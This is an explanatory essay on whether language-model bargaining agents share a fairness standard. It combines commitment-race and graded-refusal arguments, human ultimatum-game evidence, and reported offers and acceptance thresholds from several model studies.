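# Whether shared pretraining makes language-model agents converge on fairness standards

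## The question, the games and the human results

A language model is a program that learns to produce text by predicting it across a very large body of human writing. Companies increasingly use these models as agents, which act for a person or firm with little supervision, and some of these agents will have to bargain. In a bargaining problem, both sides gain from a deal, but several deals are possible and each side prefers a different one. People often reach agreement by relying on a common idea of what is fair. Different language models learn from much the same writing, so they may also apply a common standard of fairness.

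Suppose two companies ran a project together that earned 100 dollars. Company A paid 60 per cent of the costs and company B paid 40. Each sends an agent to negotiate the split, and each agent must refuse any deal it considers unfair. If the agents cannot agree, neither company gets anything. The agents will settle on 50 dollars each if both consider an equal split fair, or on 60 and 40 if both divide in proportion to costs. But if A's agent divides by costs and B's divides equally, A's will insist on 60 dollars and B's on 50. The deal then fails because the claims add up to 110 dollars.

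The two agents in the failed deal have different fairness standards. A fairness standard is the rule an agent uses to decide which division is fair, and so which offers it makes and refuses. Neither agent is greedy or mistaken, and plenty of people would defend either rule. Each company also has an interest in its own agent's rule, since the difference between the rules is worth 10 dollars.

### The race to commit

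Binding an agent to a demand in advance can win it a better deal. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo explained why in a 2019 forum post, *The Commitment Races problem*. He considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. Such an agent will take 10 dollars rather than nothing, so anyone who can convince it that their demand for the other 90 is fixed will get the 90. The same agent also gains by making fixed demands of its own. Kokotajlo compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. The first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other can only swerve or crash.

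Each agent therefore wants to bind itself before the others do, which makes this a commitment race. An agent commits "before" another, in this sense, if it fixes its own policy before it learns about the other's, regardless of clock time. This creates pressure to commit early, with little thought, and two agents that commit without knowing about each other's policies can end up with demands that no deal can satisfy. Kokotajlo described his claims as strong but weakly held, and he did not say that disaster was likely. He did think the danger was greater for software than for people, partly because a program can commit itself just by altering its own code.

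One proposed remedy is to commit to fairness. An agent with a fairness-conditioned commitment has a binding policy of accepting deals that meet a fairness standard and refusing, always or sometimes, those that do not. The "sometimes" matters. An agent that refuses every unfair offer throws away many deals that would have left it better off than nothing, and it can do nearly as well at deterring greed by refusing at random. Commenters on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024) work through the arithmetic. Take 50 of the 100 dollars as the fair share. If the other side offers $x$, less than 50, it keeps $100 - x$, and the agent accepts with a probability just under

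$$\frac{50}{100 - x}.$$

A demand for 60 dollars then succeeds slightly less than 83 per cent of the time, and a demand for 90 slightly less than 56 per cent. Either demand earns the side making it slightly under 50 dollars on average. Demanding more than half therefore never earns more on average than asking for half, however early that side commits, though many of the unfair deals still go through.

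The number 50 in that formula is an assumption. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, was open about this when he proposed an earlier version of the idea in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. In his example, one agent considers payoffs of 12 each fair, and each side gets 8 if they fail to cooperate. The other agent sincerely believes that it should get 13 and the first agent 11. Accepting that outcome would reward the other agent for having a convenient standard, so Yudkowsky suggests that the first agent accept something like 10 for itself and 11 for the other. Both still do better than 8, but the other agent gets less than the 12 it could have had, so it does not benefit from its skewed standard. Agents that honestly disagree can therefore still cooperate, but the proposal starts from a fair outcome that Yudkowsky calls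 "magical" because he does not say how to find it. A later formal treatment, *Cooperative Oracles*, has each player bring its own set of outcomes that it counts as fair.

The commitment race can return as a standard-setting race, in which companies compete over which fairness standard their agents' policies use. Suppose company A expects other companies' agents to respect fairness but to be flexible about what it requires. A then does best to give its own agent the proportional rule, make the rule unconditional and let everyone know. Company B can reason in the same way about the equal split. Kokotajlo's example of disaster has this form. Two very capable AI systems each resolve to punish bullying but measure it against different standards, and when they meet years later, they fight. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the other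 uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for.

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) makes the objection most forcefully, arguing that a commitment to fair demands solves the whole problem only if nearly every other agent makes the same one. Other agents may refuse to adapt to a firm, fair policy for the same reason the fair agent refuses to adapt to theirs, which is fear of exploitation. The essay grants that fair demands will probably be more common than aggressive ones, since more agents will accept them. How much disagreement such policies can tolerate can be calculated, but whether real agents would race to commit is disputed.

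### What common training might supply

Much of that argument concerns AI systems in general, which could have almost any values and any way of reasoning. A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) knew of no convincing argument that most superintelligences would arrive at compatible notions of fairness. Language models are a much narrower group. Their developers train them on overlapping text, which includes a great deal about who should get what. The models may acquire the same fairness prior from this text, a tendency towards a particular standard that exists before anyone instructs a model or trains it for the task. If so, A's agent and B's agent would already share a standard when they met. Neither company would gain by hurrying to install a different one, because the other's agent would refuse it.

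Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, test the conjecture that language models might make fair offers and turn down low ones, as people do, because human text dominates their training data. The rival conjecture is that they behave like the selfish player of elementary game theory and keep whatever they can. A third possibility is that a model may simply repeat answers from published bargaining experiments in its training data, though Araujo and Uhlig think this plays little or no part in their own results.

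Developers make a language model in two stages, and a preference for equal splits could come from either. In pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text in small pieces called tokens, predicts each next token, and changes its internal settings to reduce its errors. The resulting base model continues whatever text a user gives it, whether selfish or generous. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant or agent by training it on instructions with good answers, on feedback from people or other AI systems, and on rewards for completing tasks. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, steers the model towards answers that human raters prefer. Companies' pretraining texts overlap, but each company runs its own post-training and can change it. If the preference for equal splits comes from pretraining, rival companies' agents probably share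 it without anyone having planned it. If it comes from post-training, the agreement depends on several companies having made similar choices, and a company that wants a tougher negotiator can choose differently.

### Four games

Most of the evidence comes from four simple games that economists designed for people. In each game, two players divide a sum of money, here 100 dollars.

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the split. A purely self-interested dictator gives nothing. A gift shows how much the dictator will give up without the threat of retaliation, though it may also reflect a wish to look generous to the experimenter.

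The ultimatum game adds a veto. A proposer offers a division, and if the responder refuses it, both get nothing. A self-interested responder accepts any positive amount, so a self-interested proposer who knows this offers the smallest amount possible, say 1 dollar out of 100. The game measures the proposer's offer and the responder's acceptance threshold, which is the smallest share the responder will accept. Experimenters can infer the threshold from many separate responses, or they can ask for it before the responder sees any offer, which is called the strategy method.

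In John Nash's demand game, both players name a demand at the same time, without talking. If the demands total 100 dollars or less, each player receives what it asked for. Otherwise both receive nothing. Self-interest gives the players almost no guidance, because every pair of demands that adds up to 100 is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing its demand alone. If one player demands 50, the other does best to demand 50, but if one demands 90, the other does best to demand 10. To avoid failure, the players need matching expectations about who should get what. Of the four games, this one is closest to the case of two agents that have each committed without knowing what the other will do. The failed deal between companies A and B was a round of this game, with demands of 60 and 50.

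In alternating-offers bargaining the players take turns. One proposes, the other accepts or makes a counter-offer, and delay costs both of them something. Ariel Rubinstein solved the version with no final round in 1982. Let $\delta$ be the present value of a dollar that arrives one round later, and let $x$ be the fraction of the money that whoever is proposing can secure. The other player could refuse and secure $x$ a round later, which is worth $\delta x$ now, so it accepts $\delta x$ and nothing less. The proposer keeps $1 - \delta x$. That amount must equal $x$, which gives

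$$x = \frac{1}{1+\delta}.$$

With $\delta = 0.9$ the first proposer gets about 53 dollars and the other about 47. Two equally patient, selfish players would therefore split the money almost equally, so an equal split in this game is weak evidence that players care about fairness. The game is more informative when the players differ in patience. If the first proposer has a $\delta$ of 0.9 and the other player 0.8, selfish players would split the money about 71 to 29, so a pair that still divides it equally is following something other than self-interest.

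A dictator's gift, an ultimatum offer and an acceptance threshold measure different things, and the three can differ widely within one agent. A selfish proposer dividing 100 dollars may believe that responders accept 20 dollars half the time and 40 dollars 95 per cent of the time. Offering 20 then earns the proposer 40 dollars on average (half of 80), and offering 40 earns 57 (95 per cent of 60). This proposer offers 40 out of self-interest, but would give nothing as a dictator. A generous agent might offer 50 to anyone but accept 1 dollar as a responder. It has no commitment to refusing unfair deals, and a partner who discovers this can take 99. Even a threshold is not quite a fairness standard, because a responder who thinks half is fair may still take 30 rather than nothing. For agents that refuse unfair deals, thresholds and simultaneous demands bear most directly on whether a deal goes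 through.

### What people do

Proposers in ultimatum games offer more than the selfish prediction, and responders refuse more often. In the first ultimatum experiment, which Werner Güth and colleagues published in 1982, proposers offered 36.7 per cent on average, and one responder turned down 1.20 Deutsche marks out of 4. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40.4 per cent on average and responders refused 16.2 per cent of offers. The most common offer is half, according to Araujo and Uhlig's summary of the human evidence. Most refusals are of low offers. Colin Camerer and Richard Thaler, reviewing the experiments in 1995, concluded that people treat offers below roughly 20 to 30 per cent of the total as unfair.

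Gifts in the dictator game are smaller than offers in the ultimatum game. In Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis, dictators gave an average of about 28 per cent of the stake, and about 36 per cent of them gave nothing. The gap of about 12 percentage points between the two averages gives a rough idea of how much of an ordinary ultimatum offer comes from fear of refusal. The estimate is rough because the averages come from different experiments with different people.

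Responders refused about one offer in six, even though most of these experiments recruited students from a single university department, who had probably absorbed similar ideas about fairness. This suggests that a common culture may not be enough to settle the standard, although some refusals will have happened because proposers gambled on a low offer, not because the two sides disagreed about what is fair. Oosterbeek and colleagues also found that responders were less willing to accept when experimenters used the strategy method, in which responders set the lowest offer they will accept before seeing the actual one. This method is the nearest human equivalent of a binding policy. Proposers also offered more in those experiments.

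Average offers also vary widely from place to place. One study that Oosterbeek and colleagues cite found an average offer of 26 per cent among 21 participants in Peru, and another found 51 per cent among 11 in Japan. Alvin Roth and colleagues compared four cities in 1991. Behaviour in a market experiment was similar in all four, but ultimatum offers were higher in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana than in Tokyo, and lowest in Jerusalem. Such comparisons do not always replicate. Roth's group found higher offers in the United States than in Japan, but a later study by Nancy Buchan and colleagues found the opposite. Researchers who sample only one city per country also cannot separate national differences from local ones.

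Oosterbeek and colleagues found significant differences across all the regions in how responders behaved, but not in how proposers behaved. Someone who looked only at the offers would have concluded that the regions agreed. Language models learn from text written in all of these regions, and that text records people who mostly offer between 40 and 50 per cent but differ over which offers they will refuse.

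## How much agreement would prevent a race

A company has a reason to join a standard-setting race only if a different standard would win its agent more. The pass mark for a set of agents is therefore that none of them gains by switching to another standard, given how the rest respond. Whether common training gets agents over that mark depends on four claims, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one of them for evidence of the next:

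1. The agents make similar offers.
2. They apply the same fairness standard.
3. Each expects the others to apply it.
4. They hold to it even when yielding would pay.

Agents can make similar offers without applying the same standard. Suppose companies A and B run a second project and share the costs equally. The agent that divides by costs and the agent that divides equally will both offer 50 dollars out of 100, and an observer couldn't tell from these offers that they disagreed over the first project. Some agents may have no fairness standard and offer half only to avoid refusal. Araujo and Uhlig found that even the offers that looked altruistic in their experiments reflected the risk that the responder would refuse.

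Two agents can also share a standard without knowing it. Suppose both companies' agents consider half fair, but each has heard that the other company builds tough negotiators and expects a demand for 60. Each then does best to demand 40, and 20 dollars go unclaimed. An agent needn't be sure it will meet a demand for 60. If it thinks the chance is more than one in five, it expects to earn more by demanding 40 than by demanding 50. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, by Anthony DiGiovanni, gives a reason to expect such mismatches. Which way of bargaining is best depends on the mix of opponents, so capable agents that have dealt with different opponents may learn to bargain differently.

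Finally, agents that share a standard and expect each other to use it may still abandon it under pressure. For example, B's agent thinks half is fair and expects A's agent to ask for half, but then learns that A has irrevocably fixed that agent's demand at 60. B's agent accepts the remaining 40 rather than get nothing, as Kokotajlo predicts in *The Commitment Races problem*.

The standards do not have to match exactly. If each player has a set of fair outcomes, as in *Cooperative Oracles*, a deal only has to fall inside both sets. Suppose the agents are splitting 100 dollars, and A's agent counts anything below 45 as exploitation while B's counts anything below 50. Any split that gives A between 45 and 50 dollars meets both standards.

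### Simultaneous demands

Suppose agents playing the demand game for 100 dollars each independently demand 50 with probability 0.90, 40 with probability 0.05 and 60 with probability 0.05. A 60 meets a 50 in 9 per cent of meetings and another 60 in 0.25 per cent, so demands clash in 9.25 per cent of meetings.

An agent that demands 50 in this population succeeds unless it meets one that demands 60, so it earns 47.50 dollars on average. Demanding 60 succeeds only against an agent that demands 40, and earns an average of 3 dollars. Demanding 40 always succeeds and earns 40 dollars. The equal split is therefore the best demand, and no company would want its agent to switch. Disagreement still costs an average of 9.25 dollars per meeting in clashes, and another 95 cents go unclaimed when agents ask for too little.

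The equal split would survive much more disagreement than this. If nobody demanded 60, more than five in six agents would have to demand 40 before demanding 60 yielded more than demanding 50. It takes fewer agents demanding 60 to upset the equal split. Once more than one in five do so, the others do better by demanding 40, and each agent that switches to 40 makes demanding 60 more attractive.

### A visible commitment

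These figures assume that nobody sees the other side's demand in time to react to it. Now let A's agent commit to 60 where B's agent can see it, and suppose that B's agent yields, by asking for only 40, with probability $y$. A's agent earns $60y$ on average. It would have earned 50 from an equal split, so the commitment pays if

$$60y > 50, \quad\text{that is,}\quad y > \tfrac{5}{6}.$$

Against the mixed population above, where the equal demand earns only 47.50, the other side needs to yield only about 79 per cent of the time for the commitment to be worthwhile. The required rate also falls as the demand grows. A commitment to 90 is worthwhile if the other side yields more than five times in nine, and a commitment to 99 if it yields slightly more than half the time.

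An agent that cares only about its own payoff in the current deal always yields to a committed demand. So a population in which nine agents in ten demand exactly half can easily pass the test for simultaneous play, yet the first company to commit its agent to demanding 99 dollars would still gain from doing so. Evidence about simultaneous demands therefore cannot settle whether companies would race to commit.

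### Graded refusal

A visible commitment turns the demand game into an ultimatum game, because the committed side has in effect made an offer that the other side can only accept or refuse. Graded refusal, or refusing unfair offers at random, is meant for this situation. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, points out that if agents instead refused every unfair offer, two agents who disagreed by one cent about a fair share would get nothing.

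The arithmetic for a fair share of half extends to any other share. Count the money as 1 and let $f$ be the share that the responder considers fair for itself. A fair offer leaves the proposer with $1-f$. If the proposer offers a smaller share $x$ and the responder accepts with probability $p$, the proposer earns $p(1-x)$ on average. The low offer does not pay as long as this comes to less than $1-f$, which gives

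$$p < \frac{1-f}{1-x}.$$

Yudkowsky keeps the probability of acceptance just below that limit by raising the fraction to the power 1.01. If the players are splitting 100 dollars and a fair share is half, the proposer earns an average of 49.91 dollars by offering 40, 49.71 by offering 10, and 50 by making a fair offer.

The penalty for making an unfair offer is tiny, but it must be greater than zero. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2013 post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* imagines agents called "pirates" who, when two options give them the same payoff, choose the one that is worse for the other side. Such a proposer would make unfair offers only if they didn't cost it even a cent.

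In the 2013 post, each side works down a list of outcomes until the two lists meet. Every step down is a little less fair to the side making it and also worse for the other side. The 2016 version replaces the lists with random refusal of a single offer, which serves the same purpose. Yudkowsky presents this version as an informal suggestion and says that nobody has derived it from first principles in any plausible formal theory of rational choice.

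### The price of honest disagreement

Suppose the responder sincerely thinks that 60 dollars is its fair share, and the proposer, who thinks half is fair, offers 50. The responder accepts with probability at most

$$\frac{1-0.6}{1-0.5} = 0.8.$$

At least one deal in five fails, and a fifth of the value is lost. In general the fraction lost is $(f-x)/(1-x)$, which for an equal offer is twice the gap between the two standards. A gap of one percentage point loses 2 per cent of the value, and a gap of five loses 10 per cent. The loss is therefore small when agents nearly agree, but large when they differ as much as the equal and proportional rules did in the project of companies A and B.

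Some loss is unavoidable. Yudkowsky devised graded refusal in response to Stuart Armstrong's proof that no bargaining solution can both capture all the available gains and leave agents with no incentive to lie about their preferences. In the discussion of the 2013 post, Armstrong set out his own rule, under which each side receives what the *other* side thinks it deserves. In the first project, A's agent thinks B deserves 40 dollars and B's agent thinks A deserves 50, so A receives 50, B receives 40, and 10 dollars are wasted. Graded refusal loses more, about 17 dollars. If A's agent offers 40, B's agent accepts about five times in six, so A averages 50 dollars and B only 33.

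Commenters found a weakness in Armstrong's rule. What each side receives doesn't depend on its own standard, so either can threaten to lower its opinion of what the other deserves without losing anything itself. Graded refusal gives up some value so that a side making that move also loses something.

### How many agents can yield

The calculation so far assumes that every responder follows the rule. Yudkowsky considers a population with some "doves", who accept low offers more readily than the rest. Suppose ordinary responders accept 3 dollars out of 10 with probability 0.7, and doves accept it with probability 0.9. Offering 3 then earns the proposer an average of 4.90 from ordinary responders and 6.30 from doves. If more than one responder in 14 is a dove, offering 3 beats offering 5, so agreement among 92 per cent of the agents would not be enough to keep offers at 5.

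The number of doves a population can tolerate depends on how harshly everyone else refuses low offers. Human responders are fairly harsh. In one experiment that Yudkowsky cites, they accepted 5 dollars out of 10 in 96 per cent of cases, 4 dollars in 79 per cent, 3 in 45 per cent, 2 in 27 per cent and 1 in 20 per cent. Proposers who offered 3 dollars therefore earned 3.15 dollars on average, compared with 4.80 for those who offered an equal split. Yudkowsky calls this pattern more vengeful than his rule and suggests it may make sense where some people are doves.

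The table applies the same arithmetic to a sum of 100 dollars. Each entry is the proportion of responders that would have to accept any offer, however low, before the demand paid better than asking for half.

| Proposer's demand | If the rest refuse every unfair offer | If the rest refuse as the people in that experiment did | If the rest follow Yudkowsky's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 83% | 6% | 0.9% |
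| 70 | 71% | 45% | 0.8% |
| 80 | 63% | 47% | 0.8% |
| 90 | 56% | 43% | 0.7% |

Yudkowsky's curve wastes the least when agents honestly disagree, but greedy demands become profitable if even one agent in a hundred always yields. The human pattern is good at deterring large demands but poor at deterring a modest one. It was even weaker among participants who scored high on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short quiz with tempting wrong answers. They accepted 4 dollars in 92 per cent of cases, so offering 4 earned more than offering 5 (5.52 dollars against 4.95), even with no agents that always yield.

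Responders can correct for doves if they know roughly how many there are. If one responder in ten is a dove, the others need to accept an offer of 40 slightly less than 81.5 per cent of the time, instead of the 83.3 per cent the basic rule allows. The extra loss is small, but each responder bears the full loss from its own refusals while all responders share the benefit. The correction is unnecessary if proposers can tell agents apart, because they will then exploit the doves and treat everyone else fairly. This could realistically happen with language models, since a company may well know whose model it is facing.

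### Inflating one's own standard

Graded refusal stops a proposer from gaining from greedy offers, but by itself it doesn't stop a responder from overstating its fair share. If the responder announces that 60 dollars is fair, a selfish proposer does best to offer 60 and keep 40 for certain, since any lower offer earns it slightly less than 40 on average. The responder then gets 10 dollars more than an even split because of the standard it chose.

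Proposers therefore need a matching rule. Yudkowsky's example is a responder that rejects everything below 9 dollars out of 10. The proposer can offer 5, or it can offer 9 half the time and 1 otherwise, which gives the responder 4.50 on average, less than it would have got by accepting a fair split. He applies the limit even to a crude program with the number 9 written into its code, as long as somebody designed it. If agents gave in to crude programs, clever agents would gain by becoming crude programs themselves. A company that hard-codes its agent's demand is doing much the same thing.

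Suppose some proposers yield to inflated standards and the rest always offer 50. A responder that refuses everything below 60 gets 60 from the proposers that yield and nothing from the others, so it averages more than the 50 it would get from even splits only if more than five in six yield. If it instead uses graded refusal with 60 as its fair share, it still gets 60 from those that yield and averages 40 from the rest, because it accepts their offer of 50 four times in five. It then does better than an even split if more than half yield. Graded refusal therefore reduces the losses from clashes both for agents that honestly disagree and for agents that have picked their standard for profit.

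DiGiovanni describes a related problem with the step-by-step concessions of the 2013 post, using two imagined AI systems, Friendly and Clippy. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down if there is no procedure for softening a clash. It reasons that Friendly would demand more if it knew a clash would be mild, so it refuses to take part in such a procedure. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded in a situation that never arose.

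A more blatant version appears in the comments on *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a post that applies graded refusal to ordinary life. One commenter asks why a responder should stop at half when it could accept with a probability equal to the square of the share offered. Another calculates that the proposer would then do best to offer two thirds, which the responder would accept only four times in nine, so the responder would get about 3 dollars out of 10 on average. A better-designed greedy acceptance curve would work on anyone who gives in to it but fail against agents that refuse to reward threats.

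### Where the rule stops working

All of this deterrence assumes that the other side takes the responder's policy into account. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes a proposer that committed to offering a fifth before learning whom it would face, and now hopes that the responder will "roll dice well". Refusing cannot change that offer, so it only loses the responder money. DiGiovanni objected that proposers have good reason to commit in this way. Graded refusal does lose the responder less than outright refusal. Facing a fixed demand for 60, a responder averages about 33 dollars under the graded rule, compared with 40 if it yields and nothing if it refuses outright.

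The rule also assumes a single final offer. If the proposer can try again, it can demand 90 dollars first, which the responder accepts about five times in nine, and offer an equal split if the responder refuses. That earns the proposer about 72 dollars on average. To prevent this, the responder has to randomize only when it knows the offer is the last. A proposer with other customers can also avoid the penalty, and Yudkowsky warned in the 2013 post that refusal doesn't work if the other side can get the same deal elsewhere. So in a market with many agents, a few that yield can make the others' refusals less effective.

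Another problem is whether each side can trust the other's dice roll. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an employee who told his boss how likely he was to stay after each possible performance rating: certain to stay with the top one, 90 per cent with an average one and 50 per cent if he was put on an improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die and stayed. The boss never saw the roll, and the employer thought the cryptographic check the employee had offered was unnecessary. Rival companies would probably want the check, because an agent that claims to refuse at random but accepts everything looks honest most of the time.

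### What to measure

Four measurements would show whether a given set of agents passes.

Games in which both sides choose at once show the spread of demands. That spread shows how often demands clash and whether an equal demand is still the best reply to the population. Some of the problems need to involve unequal contributions, because agents with different standards give the same answer when the two sides contributed equally.

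A single cut-off may not describe which offers an agent accepts, because the agent may refuse at random. It is more useful to multiply the probability that the agent accepts each offer by what the proposer would keep. If that product is highest at an offer below the fair one, the proposer gains most on average by offering less than is fair. It also helps to vary what the proposer could have offered. Yudkowsky cites an experiment by Armin Falk and colleagues in which people accepted 2 dollars out of 10 far more often when they knew that the proposer could not offer more. An agent that does the same is responding to the proposer's choice, not only to the unequal outcome.

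Measuring how often an agent yields to a visible commitment takes many trials with each agent. An agent that follows graded refusal accepts a demand for 60 about five times in six, so a tester would need 17 trials to bring the chance of it accepting every time below 5 per cent. Larger demands reduce the number of trials needed to tell this agent from one that always accepts, since it rejects a demand for 90 nearly half the time.

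Measuring how much an agent gains by shifting its standard tests the pass mark directly. A tester gives one agent a standard that favours it more, lets the others see the change and respond as they normally would, and compares the agent's average earnings before and after. The test has to cover both proposers and responders. It also has to cover a range of rival standards, because a population that resists a demand for 60 may still give way to a demand for 90.

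## What different models offer and demand

The first researchers to test language models on fairness used the ultimatum game, which economists had long given to students. Aher and colleagues (2022) used models to simulate groups of human participants and reproduced several classic experiments, including the ultimatum game. Guo (2023) found that GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, played the game much as people do. People most often offer half, so results like these suggested that language models in general tend towards equal or nearly equal splits.

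Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, tested the still older GPT-3 on short stories instead of bare sums of money. In the stories about sharing, a character could make a generous, equal or stingy split. Among the versions of GPT-3 post-trained on instructions, larger models leaned more towards the options that look cooperative. Size made little difference in the other models. The ultimatum stories provide little evidence about deterrence, because a responder who refused an offer lost its own share but didn't reduce the proposer's. Chan and colleagues had found it too hard to write convincing stories in which both sides lost out.

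*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of 15 studies including Guo's, describes the results as strikingly consistent in direction, with models fairer, more cooperative or closer to Nash equilibrium than people. But in the ultimatum game, a fair proposer offers about half, while an equilibrium proposer offers next to nothing. A set of models could therefore fit the description even if half of them split equally and the rest kept everything. Later comparisons of many models on the same division task found roughly that kind of spread.

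### Six models and the same money

Araujo and Uhlig asked six models to propose a division of 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 dollars. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the responder was either a person or another AI, which makes 16 conditions. They began with 100 repetitions of each condition and settled on 50 because the answers varied so little. The models had no memory of their answers from earlier repetitions. The prompts gave the models no personality to play. This matters because Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, in *When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, reduced the proportion of fair offers from 91 per cent to 17 per cent by describing more selfish characters.

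The average offer ranged from 7.5 per cent of the money for GPT-5 mini to 67.9 per cent for Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B. The B gives a model's size in billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Google's Gemma 3 27B offered 23.2 per cent, a 32B model derived from DeepSeek-R1 offered 33.1, Llama 3.3 70B offered 44.1, and Mistral 7B offered 62.3.

The average of those six figures is 39.7 per cent, almost the same as the 40.4 per cent that Oosterbeek and colleagues found for people. That average is misleading, because only one of the six models, Llama 3.3 70B, comes within five points of it. Llama's own average of 44 per cent is also misleading, because its answers differed widely by role. With 10 dollars to divide, it gave away about 92 per cent when it played for itself and recommended giving about 20 per cent when it advised a person.

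An average demand near half can also hide differences between agents. Suppose that in the simultaneous demand game half of the agents ask for 60 dollars out of 100 and half ask for 40. The average demand is 50, but in a quarter of random pairings both agents ask for 60 and get nothing, and in another quarter both ask for 40 and leave 20 dollars unclaimed. If every agent asked for 50, the average would be the same and no money would be left unclaimed. A tester therefore needs the individual answers for each model and condition.

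In Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, most models' offers depended heavily on the size of the sum, which should make no difference to an agent that considers half fair. Llama 3.2 3B's offer fell by about 13 percentage points with every tenfold increase in the sum, from about 83 per cent of 10 dollars to about 44 per cent of 10,000. The larger Llama's fell by about 9 points per tenfold increase, and Mistral's and the DeepSeek model's by about 5 each. GPT-5 mini's offers hardly moved. Gemma's rose, mainly because it advised people to give more when more was at stake.

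These figures still mix people and AI systems on both sides. The table below covers only models playing for themselves against another AI. Its values come from the straight lines that Araujo and Uhlig fitted to their results, with any value below 0 or above 100 per cent set to the nearer limit.

| Model | Offer, out of 10 dollars | Offer, out of 10,000 dollars | Lowest acceptable share of 10 dollars | Lowest acceptable share of 10,000 dollars |
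|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (32B) | 54% | 6% | 19% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 5% | 19% | 16% |
| GPT-5 mini | 9% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 32% | 23% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 100% | 2% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 48% | 46% | 50% |

With 10 dollars at stake, the DeepSeek model, Gemma and Mistral all appear to favor an equal split. With 10,000 dollars at stake, the DeepSeek model and Gemma offer about a twentieth. A tester who used only small sums would have wrongly concluded that all three models share a standard.

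### What the models would accept

The last two columns of the table come from a separate set of prompts, in which Araujo and Uhlig asked each model for the lowest share it would accept. The average answer across all conditions was 0.2 per cent for GPT-5 mini, 10 for Llama 3.3 70B, 12 for Gemma, 16 for the DeepSeek model, 36 for Llama 3.2 3B and 47 for Mistral. Mistral mostly answered half, though its answers varied a good deal. Llama 3.2 3B also answered at least half, except when it played for itself against another AI, when its minimum was very low.

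Most models' offers and the minimums they accept do not seem to reflect a single idea of fairness. When splitting 10,000 dollars with another AI, Llama 3.3 70B offers everything as proposer but accepts no less than half as responder. Gemma offers 5 per cent but accepts no less than 16 per cent, so it would reject its own offer. GPT-5 mini is the most consistent of the six models, and it follows the prediction for selfish players by offering little and accepting anything. It is a dove in Yudkowsky's sense, so a company that knew it was facing GPT-5 mini could demand nearly all of the money.

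The table also allows a rough estimate of how often these models would agree. Suppose each model makes the offer shown and rejects anything below the minimum shown. There are 36 possible pairings, counting both roles and each model with itself. With 10 dollars at stake, 32 of them would end in a deal, and GPT-5 mini makes all four of the offers that fail. With 10,000 dollars at stake, only 20 would end in a deal. However, none of these pairs played each other, and the lines fit GPT-5 mini and Mistral poorly. A stated minimum is also weaker evidence than a refusal during play.

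Araujo and Uhlig gave the models two roles, one in which the model keeps the money itself and one in which it advises a person who does. An agent that acts for a company falls somewhere between the two. The models' advice varied even more. By the same fitted lines, the recommended offer for a person dividing 10 dollars with an AI ranged from nothing (Gemma) to the whole sum (Llama 3.2 3B).

### Gifts compared with offers

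In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) had ten models play both games to separate generosity from fear of refusal. They based the design on an experiment that Steffen Andersen and colleagues ran in villages in Northeast India, where the largest sum was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. The models divided sums from 20 to 200,000 rupees and were told they already owned either nothing or 493 rupees. Each model answered 150 times for every combination of game, sum and wealth.

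Andersen's group worded the instructions to strongly encourage low offers from people. They told proposers that a responder who only wants money should accept anything, so the smallest offer earns the proposer the most. Their human proposers offered only 19 per cent on average, less than half the usual figure. Polachek and colleagues kept the wording and told the models to answer as if they were human.

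| Model | Average dictator gift | Average ultimatum offer | Lowest and highest ultimatum offer across the five sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 45% | 42–50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 37% | 34–45% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 25% | 9–39% |
| Opus 4.1 | 3% | 19% | 8–37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | 2–6% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 37% | 30–40% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 35% | 28–37% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 22% | 17–32% |
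| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 5% | 0–19% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 2% | 0–6% |

Like people, the first five models in the table offered more when the other side could refuse. The only exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo when it had 200,000 rupees to divide. DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing in the dictator game, and its most common offer in the ultimatum game was one rupee.

The other five gave more to a recipient who could not refuse than to one who could. Polachek and colleagues read this as a failure to distinguish between the games. Another possible reason is that the ultimatum instructions contain a longer argument for a minimal offer than the dictator instructions do, and some of these models may have followed that stronger hint. Either way, a model's dictator gifts poorly predict its ultimatum offers. GPT-4 split the money nearly equally as a dictator, giving between 48 and 50 per cent at every sum, but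 its average offer as an ultimatum proposer never exceeded 32 per cent.

Only Gemini 1.5 Pro lowered its offer steadily as the sum grew. The others stayed roughly level or moved up and down without an obvious reason. Sonnet 4.5 offered exactly 40 per cent in all 300 answers for 200 rupees and all 300 for 2,000 rupees, but exactly 30 per cent in all 300 for 20,000. Repeating a prompt hundreds of times shows how much a model's answer varies, but not whether the model would apply the same rule to another sum. A tester who had tried only the two smaller amounts would have thought Sonnet 4.5 perfectly reliable.

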